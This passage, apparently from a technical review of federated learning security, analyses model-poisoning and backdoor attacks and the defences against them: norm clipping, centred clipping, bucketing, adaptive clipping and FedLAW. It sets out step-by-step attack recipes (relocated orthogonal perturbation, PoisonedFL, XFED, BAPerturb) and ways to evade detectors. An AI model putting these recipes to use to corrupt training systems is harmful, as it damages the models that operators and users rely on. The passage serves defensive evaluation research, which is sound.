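On CIFAR-10 with $\tau=1$, attackers who kept their updates within the threshold reduced accuracy from 40% to 32%, while those who exceeded it reduced accuracy to 10%. This contradicts the idea that attackers should avoid having their updates clipped. The server shortens the longer updates to the same length $\tau$ but keeps their direction, which does more damage to the model.

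Suppose that $g^b$ has length $\tau$ and normally distributed entries. The attacker starts at $g^b$ and moves against the signs of its entries. The update first becomes shorter and then longer, returning to length $\tau$ when its cosine with $g^b$ is about −0.27. Stopping there leaves a large honest component in the crafted update. If the attacker keeps going, the cosine approaches −0.80. After clipping, both updates have length $\tau$, but the second pushes against $g^b$ about three times as hard.

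When $\tau$ is below about $0.6\lVert g^b\rVert$, the obedient attacker has no solution, because no point on the line is short enough. The CIFAR-10 experiment with $\tau=1$ may have been close to this case. Its accuracy without an attack was 26 points lower than with $\tau=10$, so the server must have been shortening many honest gradients substantially.

Against norm clipping, the attacker's best strategy is to send a very long vector in the most harmful direction. The constrained search that works against filters is unnecessary here and can weaken the attack. Yang and colleagues similarly advise attackers who don't know the threshold to guess a high one.

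This explanation does not fit every result. Without an attack, raising the threshold from 1 to 10 made no difference to accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, which suggests that most honest gradients were shorter than 1. A malicious update of length 10, within the threshold, should then already point almost exactly along the reversed signs, yet overshooting the threshold reduced accuracy from 40% to 11%. Honest gradients may have grown much longer once the attack had damaged the model. Some of the variation may also be due to chance, since the results give only one figure per setting and no measure of spread. For example, on CIFAR-10 with $\tau=10$, overshooting tenfold left accuracy at 10% with 2% malicious clients but 32% with 5%.

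Whether clipping works depends heavily on the task. On Fashion-MNIST, a threshold of 0.1 lowered accuracy by three points without an attack, and no attack in the study reduced accuracy below 73%. On CIFAR-10, the same threshold kept the model from learning, so the attack's small effect there is not evidence that clipping worked. More rounds or a higher learning rate might have allowed training at that threshold, but would also have given the malicious gradients more time or weight.

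Yang and colleagues also test thresholds of 100 and 1,000. Without an attack, accuracy is about the same as at 10, so the server probably clipped few honest gradients. These tests are close to an attack on plain averaging with a very loose cap. One malicious client among 50 can add a vector of length 2 to the average when $\tau=100$, and a single attacker reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 64% to 9%.

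### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed measuring an update's length from a better starting point than zero. If honest updates resemble the previous round's aggregate, $v$, the server can clip each update's difference from $v$:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (u_i-v)\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i-v\rVert}\right).$$

Centred clipping carries information between rounds through the previous aggregate and worker momentum, so the lower bound for rules without memory does not apply to it. The server can repeat the clipping step within a round, using each result as the next centre, but Karimireddy and colleagues found that one step was usually enough. In one step, the attackers can still contribute up to $f\tau/n$, measured from the centre.

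Their theorem covers malicious shares $\delta$ of up to 10%. Let $\rho^2$ now denote a bound on the expected squared distance between two honest updates. After $l$ clipping steps from a centre $v_0$, with suitable thresholds, the expected squared error is at most

$$(9.7\,\delta)^l\cdot 3\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_0-\bar u\rVert^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2,$$

where $\bar u$ is the honest mean. With 10% malicious clients, the second term alone allows an error 20 times as large as $\rho$. Karimireddy and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise the constants. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, centred clipping with momentum gave results close to training without attackers against both *A Little Is Enough* and the reversed mean, and did better than the other rules in almost every test.

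### Attacking the centre

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura et al., 2022) argues that these results gave a false sense of security. The older attacks add a harmful vector to the current honest mean, while the server measures distance from the previous aggregate. The gap between the honest mean and the previous aggregate therefore uses up part of each malicious update's permitted length.

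For example, suppose the honest mean is at distance 3 from the centre, and the attacker adds to it a harmful vector of length 1, perpendicular to the line between them. The malicious update is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ from the centre. With $\tau=1$, clipping reduces the harmful part to 0.32 and leaves 0.95 of movement towards the honest mean. If the attacker adds the harmful vector to the centre instead, clipping leaves it unchanged.

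The attacker can calculate the centre, because the server sends every client the model in each round. Subtracting the new model from the previous one and dividing by the learning rate gives the last aggregate. The attack of Özfatura and colleagues, relocated orthogonal perturbation, has four steps:

1. Choose a target between the previous aggregate and the current honest mean, by default 90% of the way towards the previous aggregate.
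2. Take a vector with 1 in every coordinate and remove the part that points along the target.
3. Scale what remains to length 1.
4. Add the result to the previous aggregate and send the sum.

With $\tau=1$, this update is exactly at the threshold. The right angle keeps it from being an obvious reversal of the honest updates, and starting from the same vector of ones each round keeps the pushes in similar directions.

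Özfatura and colleagues found that the cosine between successive perturbations of *A Little Is Enough* was 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 with $\beta=0.99$, so momentum did not break up the attack's direction. When they reversed the perturbation's sign every other round, training with trimmed mean converged normally, because the attack had relied on its perturbations accumulating across rounds.

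The table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with identically distributed data, true centred clipping, and 5 malicious clients among 25.

| Threshold and attack | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=0.9$ | $\beta=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau=0.1$, *A Little Is Enough* | 41 | 72 | 80 |
| $\tau=0.1$, relocated perturbation | 20 | 40 | 65 |
| $\tau=1$, *A Little Is Enough* | 37 | 80 | 85 |
| $\tau=1$, relocated perturbation | 23 | 46 | 49 |

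With $\tau=1$ and $\beta=0.99$, *A Little Is Enough* left accuracy at 85%, while the relocated attack reduced it to 49%. Attacks that reversed the mean, used wrong labels or flipped gradient signs left it between 82% and 86%. With heterogeneous data, the relocated attack reduced accuracy to 26%, compared with 61% for *A Little Is Enough*. Özfatura and colleagues designed the relocated attack for centred clipping, but it also outperformed *A Little Is Enough* against trimmed mean and the geometric median at $\beta=0.99$.

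Fewer attackers did much less damage when the clients used strong momentum. At $\tau=1$ and $\beta=0.99$, accuracy was 85% with one attacker, 80% with two and 66% with three. Without momentum, a single attacker among the 25 clients reduced accuracy to 60%.

The main results assume that the attacker knows the benign updates, but the attack does not require this knowledge. If the target is the previous aggregate itself, the attacker needs only the learning rate and the models that the server sends out. In a separate test with identically distributed data, this version reduced accuracy to 40% with $\beta=0.9$ and 57% with $\beta=0.99$.

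A filter based on angles would not easily catch the attack. With $\tau=1$ and $\beta=0.9$, the average cosine similarity to the previous aggregate was 0.07 for honest updates and 0.44 for malicious ones, so a server that discarded the updates least aligned with that aggregate would have removed honest clients first.

### Why a smaller threshold is not enough

Without momentum, accuracy was about the same at $\tau=0.1$ as at $\tau=1$, even though, going by the bound $f\tau/n$, the attack should be ten times weaker at the smaller threshold. This may be because the centre carries any displacement over to the next round.

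Suppose that honest updates lie at distance $S$ from their mean, in unrelated directions, and that repeated attacks have moved the centre a distance $e$ from that mean. If $S$ is much larger than $\tau$, the server clips every honest difference to length $\tau$, and most of this length is noise. Only a share $e/\sqrt{S^2+e^2}$ of it points back towards the honest mean. The centre stops drifting when the honest pull equals the malicious push:

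$$(n-f)\,\tau\,\frac{e}{\sqrt{S^2+e^2}} = f\tau, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{f}{\sqrt{n(n-2f)}}\,S.$$

The threshold $\tau$ again cancels out of the final distance between the centre and the honest mean, which is about $0.26S$ with 5 attackers among 25 clients. A smaller $\tau$ only makes the centre take longer to move that far.

If $\tau$ is large enough for the server to leave honest updates unclipped, the same kind of calculation gives a displacement of $f\tau/(n-f)$, or $0.25\tau$ in this example. Honest noise no longer affects the result, so reducing that noise with momentum cannot help. This fits the experiments, where raising $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increased accuracy from 40% to 65% at $\tau=0.1$ but by only three percentage points at $\tau=1$.

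A server therefore needs both strong momentum and a threshold that shrinks with the honest spread. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend scaling the threshold by $1-\beta$ for this form of momentum. By that rule, a threshold of 1 at $\beta=0.99$ corresponds to a threshold of 100 without momentum, which may explain why it constrained the attacker so little.

A very small threshold may make the server follow the honest mean too slowly, because the new aggregate can be at most $\tau$ away from the last one. With heterogeneous data, $\tau=0.1$ and $\beta=0.99$, training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 failed to converge properly even when every client was honest. Özfatura and colleagues say that this contradicts the earlier claim that centred clipping is stable across thresholds. The contradiction is only partial, because Karimireddy and colleagues tested stability without momentum and with identically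 distributed data.

### Bucketing and a moving centre

Bucketing was meant to make clipping work better on heterogeneous data. The server randomly divides the clients into groups of $s$, averages each group's updates and clips the averages. If the updates are independent, an average of $s$ honest ones has $1/s$ of the variance of a single update, so unusual clients stand out less.

Bucketing does little against an attacker who keeps within the threshold, because vectors no longer than $\tau$ have an average no longer than $\tau$. If all the updates satisfy this limit, the server doesn't clip any group, and averaging equally sized groups gives the same result as averaging all the clients' updates without bucketing.

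It can make matters worse when attackers overshoot. A single malicious client with a long enough update can determine the direction of its whole group. If the $f$ attackers land in different groups, the server clips $f$ of the $n/s$ group averages to length $\tau$ in the attackers' direction, and their total contribution can approach

$$\frac{f\tau}{n/s} = \frac{sf\tau}{n}.$$

This is $s$ times the limit without bucketing. The server could lower $\tau$ because honest group averages are closer together, but independent honest noise shrinks only by a factor of $\sqrt s$.

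Yang and colleagues tested bucketing on FEMNIST with $s$ up to 10 and thresholds $\tau$ from 10 to 1,000. (They call $s$ the number of groups, but in their formula it is the size of each group.) Their attack left accuracy between 3% and 15% in every case, compared with 91% to 93% without an attack. With $\tau=10$, 5% malicious clients were enough to reduce accuracy to 10%.

Özfatura and colleagues use groups differently in their own defence, sequential centred clipping. The server sorts clients by the angle between their updates and the previous aggregate, then divides them into clusters of similar clients. It forms small groups by drawing one client at random from each cluster. Malicious clients that send nearly the same vector should fall into the same cluster and so end up in different groups. The server then clips the first group's average around the previous aggregate, uses the result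 as the centre for the second group, and so on. The attackers cannot predict which centre will apply to them.

With groups of three and $\beta=0.9$, this defence reached nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as training without attackers, with both identically distributed and heterogeneous data. Clipping twice restored full accuracy under the relocated attack at every $\beta$, but other attacks then did about as much damage as they do to ordinary centred clipping.

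Özfatura and colleagues acknowledge that if malicious updates make different angles with the centre, they fall into several clusters, and one group may then contain more than one attacker. An attacker could try to exploit this weakness by deliberately varying its updates.

Another oddity of the algorithm as printed is that if successive group averages are within $\tau$ of each other, the server moves all the way to each one in turn, so the final aggregate is the average of the last three clients. With five attackers spread over nine groups, the last group contains an attacker in 5 out of 9 rounds, and that attacker then has a third of the weight. The average malicious weight is about 19%, almost the same as the 20% under plain averaging. The defence's success against the relocated attack is good evidence that the old attack depended on a known centre, but it does not show how well an attack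 designed for the new rule would work.

### A threshold that follows the updates

Another response is to set the clipping threshold from the updates themselves. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) first proves that clipping at a fixed $\tau$ destroys $(f,\kappa)$-robustness, even if the server then applies a robust aggregator. For example, if all honest clients send the same vector of length $2\tau$, their spread is zero, so the criterion allows no error. Clipping halves the vector, so the output is wrong by at least $\tau$, and no finite $\kappa$ satisfies the criterion.

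Their method, adaptive robust clipping, works as follows:

1. Sort the updates by length.
2. Compute $k=\lfloor 2f(n-f)/n\rfloor$.
3. Shorten the $k$ longest updates to the length of the next longest one.
4. Pass all the updates to a robust aggregator.

For 50 clients and 10 attackers, $k$ is 16, so the server shortens the 16 longest updates to the length of the 17th. Since $k$ is at least the number of attackers $f$, the $k+1$ longest updates always include an honest one. This clipping threshold therefore cannot exceed the length of the longest honest update.

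In the earlier example for minimum-diameter averaging, five honest clients sent 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and two attackers each sent 14.9, which raised the output to 10.2, more than any honest value. Here $k$ is 2, so adaptive clipping reduces both malicious values to 10 before averaging. The output becomes 8.2, which is closer to the honest mean of 5 but still far from it.

Allouah and colleagues prove that if an aggregator is $(f,\kappa)$-robust, it remains robust after adaptive clipping with a coefficient of at most

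$$\kappa+\frac{2f}{n-2f}.$$

Because no aggregator can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, this is at most three times the original value. The worst-case guarantee is therefore somewhat weaker, but the final aggregate can never be longer than the longest honest update. Ordinary robust aggregators do not guarantee this limit.

A second theorem uses this limit to show that adaptive clipping can beat the usual lower bound under heterogeneity if the honest gradients are not too large at the start of training. That bound grows to infinity as the malicious share approaches $1/(2+B^2)$, the breaking point, where $B$ measures how quickly differences between clients grow with the gradient. Adaptive clipping avoids this growth because its output stays bounded.

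The theorem applies only very close to the breaking point. With $B=1$, the breaking point is one third, and halving the error bound requires a malicious share within about 0.02% of that value. A system would need more than 5,000 clients to have a share that close to one third without reaching it. The theorem suggests why the method helps, but it does not explain results with 11 or 17 clients.

Those results are nonetheless strong. The table gives the lowest accuracy (%) over five attacks on CIFAR-10, with one attacker among 17 clients. For each attack, Allouah and colleagues took the highest accuracy reached during training. All the aggregators used nearest-neighbour mixing, a step from *Fixing by Mixing* that replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it.

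| Aggregator | Moderate heterogeneity, no clipping | Moderate, adaptive clipping | High heterogeneity, no clipping | High, adaptive clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 52 | 68 | 41 | 61 |
| Geometric median | 41 | 67 | 16 | 60 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43 | 69 | 14 | 63 |
| Multi-Krum | 51 | 69 | 41 | 60 |

Without attackers, plain averaging reached 76.5% accuracy with moderate heterogeneity and 70% with high heterogeneity, so adaptive clipping recovered most of the accuracy lost to a single attacker. On MNIST, where clients had extremely different data, trimmed mean and the geometric median reached only about 15% in the worst case with one attacker among 11 clients. Adaptive clipping raised this to over 85%. It made little difference when clients' data were similar and there were few attackers.

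In the same kind of test, on MNIST with three attackers and ten honest clients, clipping at a fixed threshold of 2 protected training against attackers who flipped the signs of their gradients, but failed completely against attackers who trained on wrong labels.

Adaptive clipping stopped helping when the starting parameters were poor. Allouah and colleagues multiplied a good set of initial parameters by up to 5. At a factor of 5, accuracy with adaptive clipping was about 10%, no better than without it. Training without any attackers also failed at that factor, so the result reflects the starting parameters more than the defence.

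The named attacks, such as the reversed mean, flipped signs and wrong labels, were not designed for adaptive clipping. An attack designed for it would keep malicious updates just below the length at which the server begins to clip, and optimise their direction. An attacker who knows the honest updates can calculate this length. The robust aggregator applied after clipping would still restrict the attack, so it might do less damage than the attacks on norm clipping alone. Measuring how much protection remains would require an experiment with an optimised direction.

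### Norm bounds against backdoors

Clipping has a better case against backdoors that need a large change to the model. Model replacement can install a backdoored model $x$ in one round of plain averaging. Under norm clipping with learning rate $\eta$, the attackers need at least

$$\frac{n\,\lVert x-\theta_t\rVert}{\eta f\tau}$$

rounds to make the same change. If the required change has length $\tau$, one attacker among 50 clients needs at least 50 rounds at a learning rate of 1. The honest clients continue to train in the meantime and may undo some of the change.

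*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* found that norm clipping and a small amount of added noise mitigated backdoor attacks on a handwriting dataset without hurting the model's overall performance. Honest clients in that study could hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs that the attacker wanted the model to misclassify. Their updates would then counteract the backdoor in every round, and a norm bound stops the attacker from outweighing them just by sending larger updates.

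*Attack of the Tails* avoids this opposition by choosing inputs that honest clients rarely have. Its edge-case backdoors target examples that look easy to classify but come from the tail of the data distribution. Few honest updates correct the model's answers on these inputs, so small malicious changes can accumulate. The paper reports successful attacks on image classification, text prediction and sentiment analysis, among other tasks. The two findings are compatible because a norm bound slows a backdoor, while its eventual success depends largely on how strongly honest clients' data counteract it.

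CRFL, a defence that clips the model's parameters and adds noise to them, can certify that a trigger below a certain size will not change the model's prediction. When Yang and colleagues used their agnostic backdoor attack on it, CRFL could not certify any test image for a trigger with a Euclidean norm above 0.0035. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than changing a single pixel by one step on a 256-level grey scale. The server therefore had no useful guarantee against a visible trigger, although this does not prove that larger triggers worked.

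## Tests with weaker attackers and fewer compromised clients

Most of the experiments so far gave the attacker at least 5% of the clients, and often 20% or more. Every client usually took part in every round, and the attacker could often see the benign updates. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses federated learning for next-word prediction and has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of its clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that these assumptions make untargeted attacks look far more dangerous than they are. Two of them had designed the Min-Max attack a year earlier, and the other two worked at Google.

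### Which attackers are realistic

They classify attackers by objective, knowledge and capability. The objective depends on whether the attacker wants to disrupt the service or to evade detection, whether it targets all inputs or particular ones, and whether the wrong answer has to be a specific one. Knowledge covers the model and the benign clients' data, but Shejwalkar and colleagues rule out access to other people's data as impractical. That leaves three questions:

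- Does the attacker write updates directly (model poisoning), or only change the data on its devices (data poisoning)?
- Can it see the current model?
- Can it adapt during training, or only prepare the attack once beforehand?

They consider two of the eight combinations realistic. An attacker who can write updates has broken into the device's software, so it can also see the model and would adapt to it in every round. An attacker who can only change data cannot see the model being trained, because phones keep that model separate from the model that makes predictions. This attacker has nothing to adapt to, so it prepares its data once.

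Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that attackers could use data poisoning on up to 0.1% of clients and model poisoning on up to 0.01%. They base these rates on surveys of production systems and discussions among specialists, not measurements of actual attacks. Their main argument is that compromising many clients would be expensive. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and disable their protections, rent a network of hijacked devices, or build one through a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid malware detection and keep up with frequent changes to the training code. Anyone with that much access could make more money from bank fraud. An insider who could reach more than 10% of clients could probably control the server too.

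The attacker's cost depends on the number of compromised devices, so the realistic share of compromised clients should depend on the size of the system. At $25 per device, compromising 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. Compromising 20% of a system with 1,000 clients, the smallest that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider for training across personal devices, would cost $5,000.

They also consider model poisoning implausible in systems of up to 100 institutions, such as banks, because these have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. They did not test this case, but they did test users who give poisoned data to such institutions and found no effect, even with plain averaging.

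### Results at low rates

The main simulations had 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 selected per round. For data poisoning, malicious clients trained on mislabelled examples and adjusted the amount of bad data to suit the aggregator. For model poisoning, the researchers developed a new attack, projected gradient ascent. The attacker trains the current model to increase its loss on clean data and uses the resulting change as the direction of the malicious update. The attacker then searches for the best scaling factor, as in the earlier attacks.

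Plain averaging gave the following accuracies (%):

| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

(These figures are from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives losses on FEMNIST of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning.)

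With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point at these rates, and also when 1% of clients were malicious. A longer test ran training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, in case the damage built up slowly. Accuracy fell by less than five points with norm clipping and did not fall with the other two aggregators.

The limits on norm clipping from the previous section help explain this. If 0.1% of clients are malicious, they can add a vector of length at most $0.001\tau$ to the average in a typical round. They could reverse an unclipped honest mean only if the threshold $\tau$ were at least 999 times the mean's length. Over 5,000 rounds at a learning rate of 1, their contributions add up to at most about $5\tau$, even if they all point the same way. With 20% malicious clients, the total could reach $1000\tau$.

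Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend norm clipping for large systems. A production server may select up to 5,000 clients per round, and Multi-Krum requires a lot of computation at that scale. The more complex rules also did not always do better when a high share of clients was malicious. With 10% malicious clients, trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm clipping on FEMNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10.

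### The weaker case for plain averaging

The paper also describes plain averaging as "highly robust" in production, because most rounds include no malicious client. With 50 clients per round and a malicious share of 0.01%, a malicious client appears about once in 200 rounds. When one does, the attack on plain averaging multiplies its update by a number as large as $10^{20}$, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the model then stops learning. The reported accuracies don't show this, because they again come from each model's best round.

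If a server selected 5,000 clients per round at the same malicious share, about 39% of rounds would include an attacker, and the chance of ten clean rounds in a row would be below 1%. The simulated losses also depend on how the researchers represented such low rates. Their CIFAR-10 system normally had 1,000 clients, so a malicious share of 0.01% would be a tenth of a client.

The researchers chose to study untargeted attacks partly because an operator might not notice an accuracy loss of a few points, which could still help a competitor. By that standard, some of the losses under plain averaging are not small, since model poisoning reduced accuracy by 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase. At low malicious shares, the evidence for norm clipping is much stronger than the evidence for plain averaging.

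The study leaves out backdoors and assumes that operators can prevent attackers from registering large numbers of fake clients.

### PoisonedFL: the same direction in every round

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) reject the assumption about fake clients, arguing that an attacker could use Android emulators to simulate many phones on a laptop. These fake clients have no genuine data and see no benign updates, so the attacker knows only the models the server sends out.

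Xie and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier attacks to malicious updates that cancel out across rounds. They measured how often each coordinate of the malicious update changed sign between rounds when the server used trimmed mean on MNIST. For Fang and colleagues' attack, the rate stayed at about 10% for almost 1,000 rounds, and the model performed badly. The rate then rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

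A simple model shows how much these sign changes matter. Suppose that an attacker pushes a parameter by a distance $a$ each round and reverses direction with probability $q$. After many rounds $T$, the typical total displacement is

$$a\sqrt{T\,\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

For $q=0.4$ and 1,000 rounds, this is about $39a$. An attacker who never reverses direction moves the parameter $1000a$.

PoisonedFL fixes the direction before training begins. It draws a random vector $s$, with +1 or −1 for each parameter, and every fake client sends

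$$u_t = \lambda_t\,(v_t\odot s),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. The vector $v_t$ has length 1 and no negative entries, and sets the relative size of the change to each parameter. The scaling factor $\lambda_t$ sets the overall length. In each round, the attacker:

1. Computes the last change in the global model and subtracts its own last update, scaled to the same length.
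2. Takes the absolute values of what remains and scales them to length 1. This gives $v_t$, a rough estimate of how strongly honest clients are changing each parameter.
3. Sets $\lambda_t$ to $c_t$ times the length of the last global change, starting with $c_t=8$.
4. Counts how many parameters have moved in the direction of $s$ over the last 50 rounds. If the count is not significantly above half, it reduces $c_t$ by 30%, though never below 0.5.

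The last step replaces the explicit constraint. If the server has been discarding the malicious updates, about half of the parameters should match $s$ by chance. In a model with a million parameters, the standard deviation of that count is 500, and a match of 50.12% is significant at the 1% level used in the experiments, so the attacker can detect a slight influence on the model without knowing the aggregator.

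The direction does not need to oppose honest training, because moving a trained model far enough in a random direction usually ruins it. But consistency alone is not enough. *A Little Is Enough* is nearly as consistent, yet it had almost no effect against most defences in Xie and colleagues' tests, probably because it moved the model too little.

The main tests of PoisonedFL had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so 16.7% of all clients were malicious. The server selected 10% of clients per round, so about 24 of the 144 selected were fake. On MNIST, PoisonedFL cut accuracy with Multi-Krum from 98% to 25%. Min-Max left it at 94%, even though that attacker could see every benign update. Across five datasets, eight defences and plain averaging, PoisonedFL reduced the model to roughly random guessing or worse in 29 of 45 cases. It did the least damage against FLAME on the Purchase data,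 where accuracy fell from 88% to 72%.

With 60 fake clients, or 5% of the number of genuine ones, the attack still broke every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Choosing the scaling factor carefully mattered mainly against defences that discard whole updates. Against the median, trimmed mean and norm clipping, an enormous scaling factor worked about as well as a carefully chosen one.

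### XFED: attackers who do not communicate

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, remove a different requirement, that malicious clients exchange information. They imagine malware that infects many phones and attacks from each one separately, with no central server that a firewall could block. An infected client first trains honestly and obtains a result $\phi$. In the stronger version of the attack, it then sends

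$$\phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert}.$$

It estimates $\mu$ from the changes between successive global models. For each coordinate, it adds the median change to four times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median), and $\mu$ is the length of the resulting vector. Mouri and colleagues expect the distance between successive models to become comparable to the distance between honest clients. The estimate is probably too low if honest updates are very noisy, because averaging removes much of the noise from the global model.

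In the paper's formulas, $\phi$ is the client's whole local model, not the change it made in that round. If the code does the same, the attack pulls every weight towards zero. All clients start the round from the same global model, so the attackers would all pull in nearly the same direction, which may be why they do not need to communicate.

With XFED, the attacker doesn't need to run a command network but still has to infect the devices. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy with the FLAME defence from 84% to 17%. Most of the experiments had 20% malicious clients, which would mean 200,000 infected phones in a system of a million. They also had only 30 to 200 clients, all taking part in every round.

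In a test on the Purchase data with thousands of clients, the server selected 1% of them per round. XFED cut accuracy from 74% to 13% with trimmed mean and from 75% to 35% with Multi-Krum. Mouri and colleagues report that XFED beat other attacks by a substantial margin in almost all cases in this setting, but PoisonedFL lowered accuracy slightly more with both of these aggregators. XFED had little effect on FLTrust, a defence that gives the server some clean data of its own.

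PoisonedFL did much worse in Mouri and colleagues' experiments than in those of Xie and colleagues, who invented it. On MNIST with Multi-Krum, it lowered accuracy by 5 points instead of 73. Mouri and colleagues say that the attack is sensitive to its settings and does not suit small systems. The length of training may also matter, since the attack relies on its effect building up over many rounds. Mouri and colleagues' MNIST runs lasted 275 rounds, compared with roughly 2,500 in Xie and colleagues' study.

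XFED's results against FLAME are also hard to compare with earlier ones. The paper describes FLAME only as a filter on each update's distance from the global model. If the code follows that description, the attack defeated a simpler defence than the original FLAME.

### BAPerturb: estimating the centre of the accepted region

A third recent attack, BAPerturb, uses the previous global update as an estimate of where the next accepted updates will lie. Zhao, Shi and colleagues, in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, start with gradients from the malicious clients. For aggregators that discard updates outside a boundary, they optimise each gradient $w$ around the estimated centre $c$:

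$$\min_w\ 1-\cos(w,c)+\gamma\lVert w-c\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \cos(w,c)\ge\cos\theta_{\min},\quad \lVert w-c\rVert\ge M.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a weight that balances angle against distance. The attackers then flip the signs of some coordinates.

The optimisation does not look harmful by itself. If the attacker could choose any vector, the best one would lie at distance $M$ from $c$ and, for small $M$, point in the same direction as $c$. Most of the harm must therefore come from the sign flips. Flipping a random share $q$ of the signs leaves the update's length unchanged and reduces its cosine with the original to about $1-2q$. With a quarter of the signs flipped, the cosine is about 0.5. Norm clipping cannot detect this change, but an angle filter might.

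FLAME held up well, with an error rate of 18% on CIFAR-10 and under 2% on MNIST. Bulyan's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 90%, equivalent to random guessing. DnC's was 85%, although it had lost only 6 points to its designers' own adaptive attack on the same dataset.

The server selected 10% of 1,000 or more clients in each of 2,000 training rounds. However, Zhao and colleagues say only that the attacker controls less than half of the clients. An 85% error rate would be alarming if 5% of clients were malicious but much less surprising at 45%. The printed algorithm also adds the cosine, a single number, where it needs the cosine's gradient, which makes the attack difficult to reproduce from the paper.

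### The results on one scale

The table compares the four studies on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in per cent.

| Study and aggregator | Malicious share of all clients | Clients selected per round | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, norm clipping | up to 1% | 25 to 50 | 86.6 | above 85.6 |
| Xie and colleagues, norm clipping | 16.7% | 10% | 65.0 | 10.0 |
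| Xie and colleagues, Multi-Krum | 16.7% | 10% | 65.3 | 10.0 |
| Mouri and colleagues, trimmed mean | 20% | all | 80.4 | 29.2 |
| Mouri and colleagues, Multi-Krum | 20% | all | 81.6 | 59.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, trimmed mean | below 50% | 10% | about 87 | 10.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Multi-Krum | below 50% | 10% | about 88 | 54.4 |

The baselines for Zhao and colleagues are estimates, because their main results don't include accuracy without an attack. The table instead uses the accuracy under the least effective attack they tried.

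These results mostly do not contradict one another, because they assume very different shares of malicious clients. Mouri and colleagues explicitly disagree that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems, but attacks by 20% of clients cannot settle whether it is enough when 0.01% are malicious. PoisonedFL shows that an attacker with enough clients needs no benign gradients, knowledge of the aggregator or full participation, but no test used less than 1% malicious clients, so it does not show that the attack works at 0.1%. Under norm clipping, the limit of about $5\tau$ over 5,000 rounds would still apply to its fixed direction.

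The main disagreement is therefore about how many clients an attacker can obtain, which these experiments do not measure. A low percentage of malicious clients is plausible for a very large app if phones have to prove that they are genuine. In a small system with open registration, malicious clients could easily reach 5%, the level at which PoisonedFL broke most defences.

### How researchers test new defences

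Testing a defence against an old attack can show that it is inadequate, but a defence that passes may only be good at recognising that attack. Xie and colleagues demonstrated this by designing defences against PoisonedFL and then adapting the attack to them.

The first detector counted how many signs changed between a client's successive updates and flagged the clients whose signs changed least. It identified the fake clients accurately until they began flipping a random 8% of the signs in their updates each round. Successive malicious updates then differed in about 15% of their signs, detection accuracy fell to zero, and the attack still ruined the model.

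A second detector looked for clients that sent nearly identical updates. The attackers responded by adding independent random noise, about 1.2 times as long as the original update, to each copy. The noise hid the similarity but largely cancelled in the average. With 24 fake clients, it would shrink to about a quarter of the original update's length, while the update they shared would remain. Testing only the original attack could have made both defences look successful.

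FedLAW, a defence from the 2026 ICLR conference, shows what a tailored test would need to include. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, have the server learn how much weight to give each client. Each round has two exchanges. Clients first send gradients $g_i$, which the server uses to compute a trial model. They then report their losses $f_i$ and gradients $\tilde g_i$ on the trial model. The server changes client $i$'s weight $w_i$ to

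$$h_i = w_i + \alpha\beta\Big\langle g_i,\ \sum_j w_j\tilde g_j\Big\rangle - \beta f_i,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. It keeps the clients with the highest values and adjusts their weights to add up to 1, with a cap on each. A client gains weight if its gradient agrees with the others or if it reports a low loss.

Parsa and colleagues evaluated FedLAW on two datasets with five types of attack. In one MNIST experiment, 40% of clients used an inverse gradient attack, and the server quickly learned to give them little weight. This attack is relatively easy to counter because a reversed gradient tends to align poorly with the honest ones. An attacker who knew the rule could report a loss of zero and search for the most harmful gradient that still aligned well enough with the others. If the server kept 120 of 200 clients with equal weights and all 80 attackers were among them,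 the attackers would have two thirds of the total weight.

The paper's robustness theorem covers such an attacker if no malicious gradient is longer than the longest honest one, but its guarantee is weak in this example. Let $H$ be the typical distance between a client's expected gradient and the honest mean. With 80 malicious clients among 200, the error bound is more than 32 times $H$, before adding sampling noise and other terms. The theorem guarantees that the aggregate points in a useful direction only when the honest mean gradient is longer than that bound, which is unlikely when clients' data differ greatly. Experiments with tailored attacks are therefore needed to find out how well the defence works against attackers who do more than reverse the gradient.

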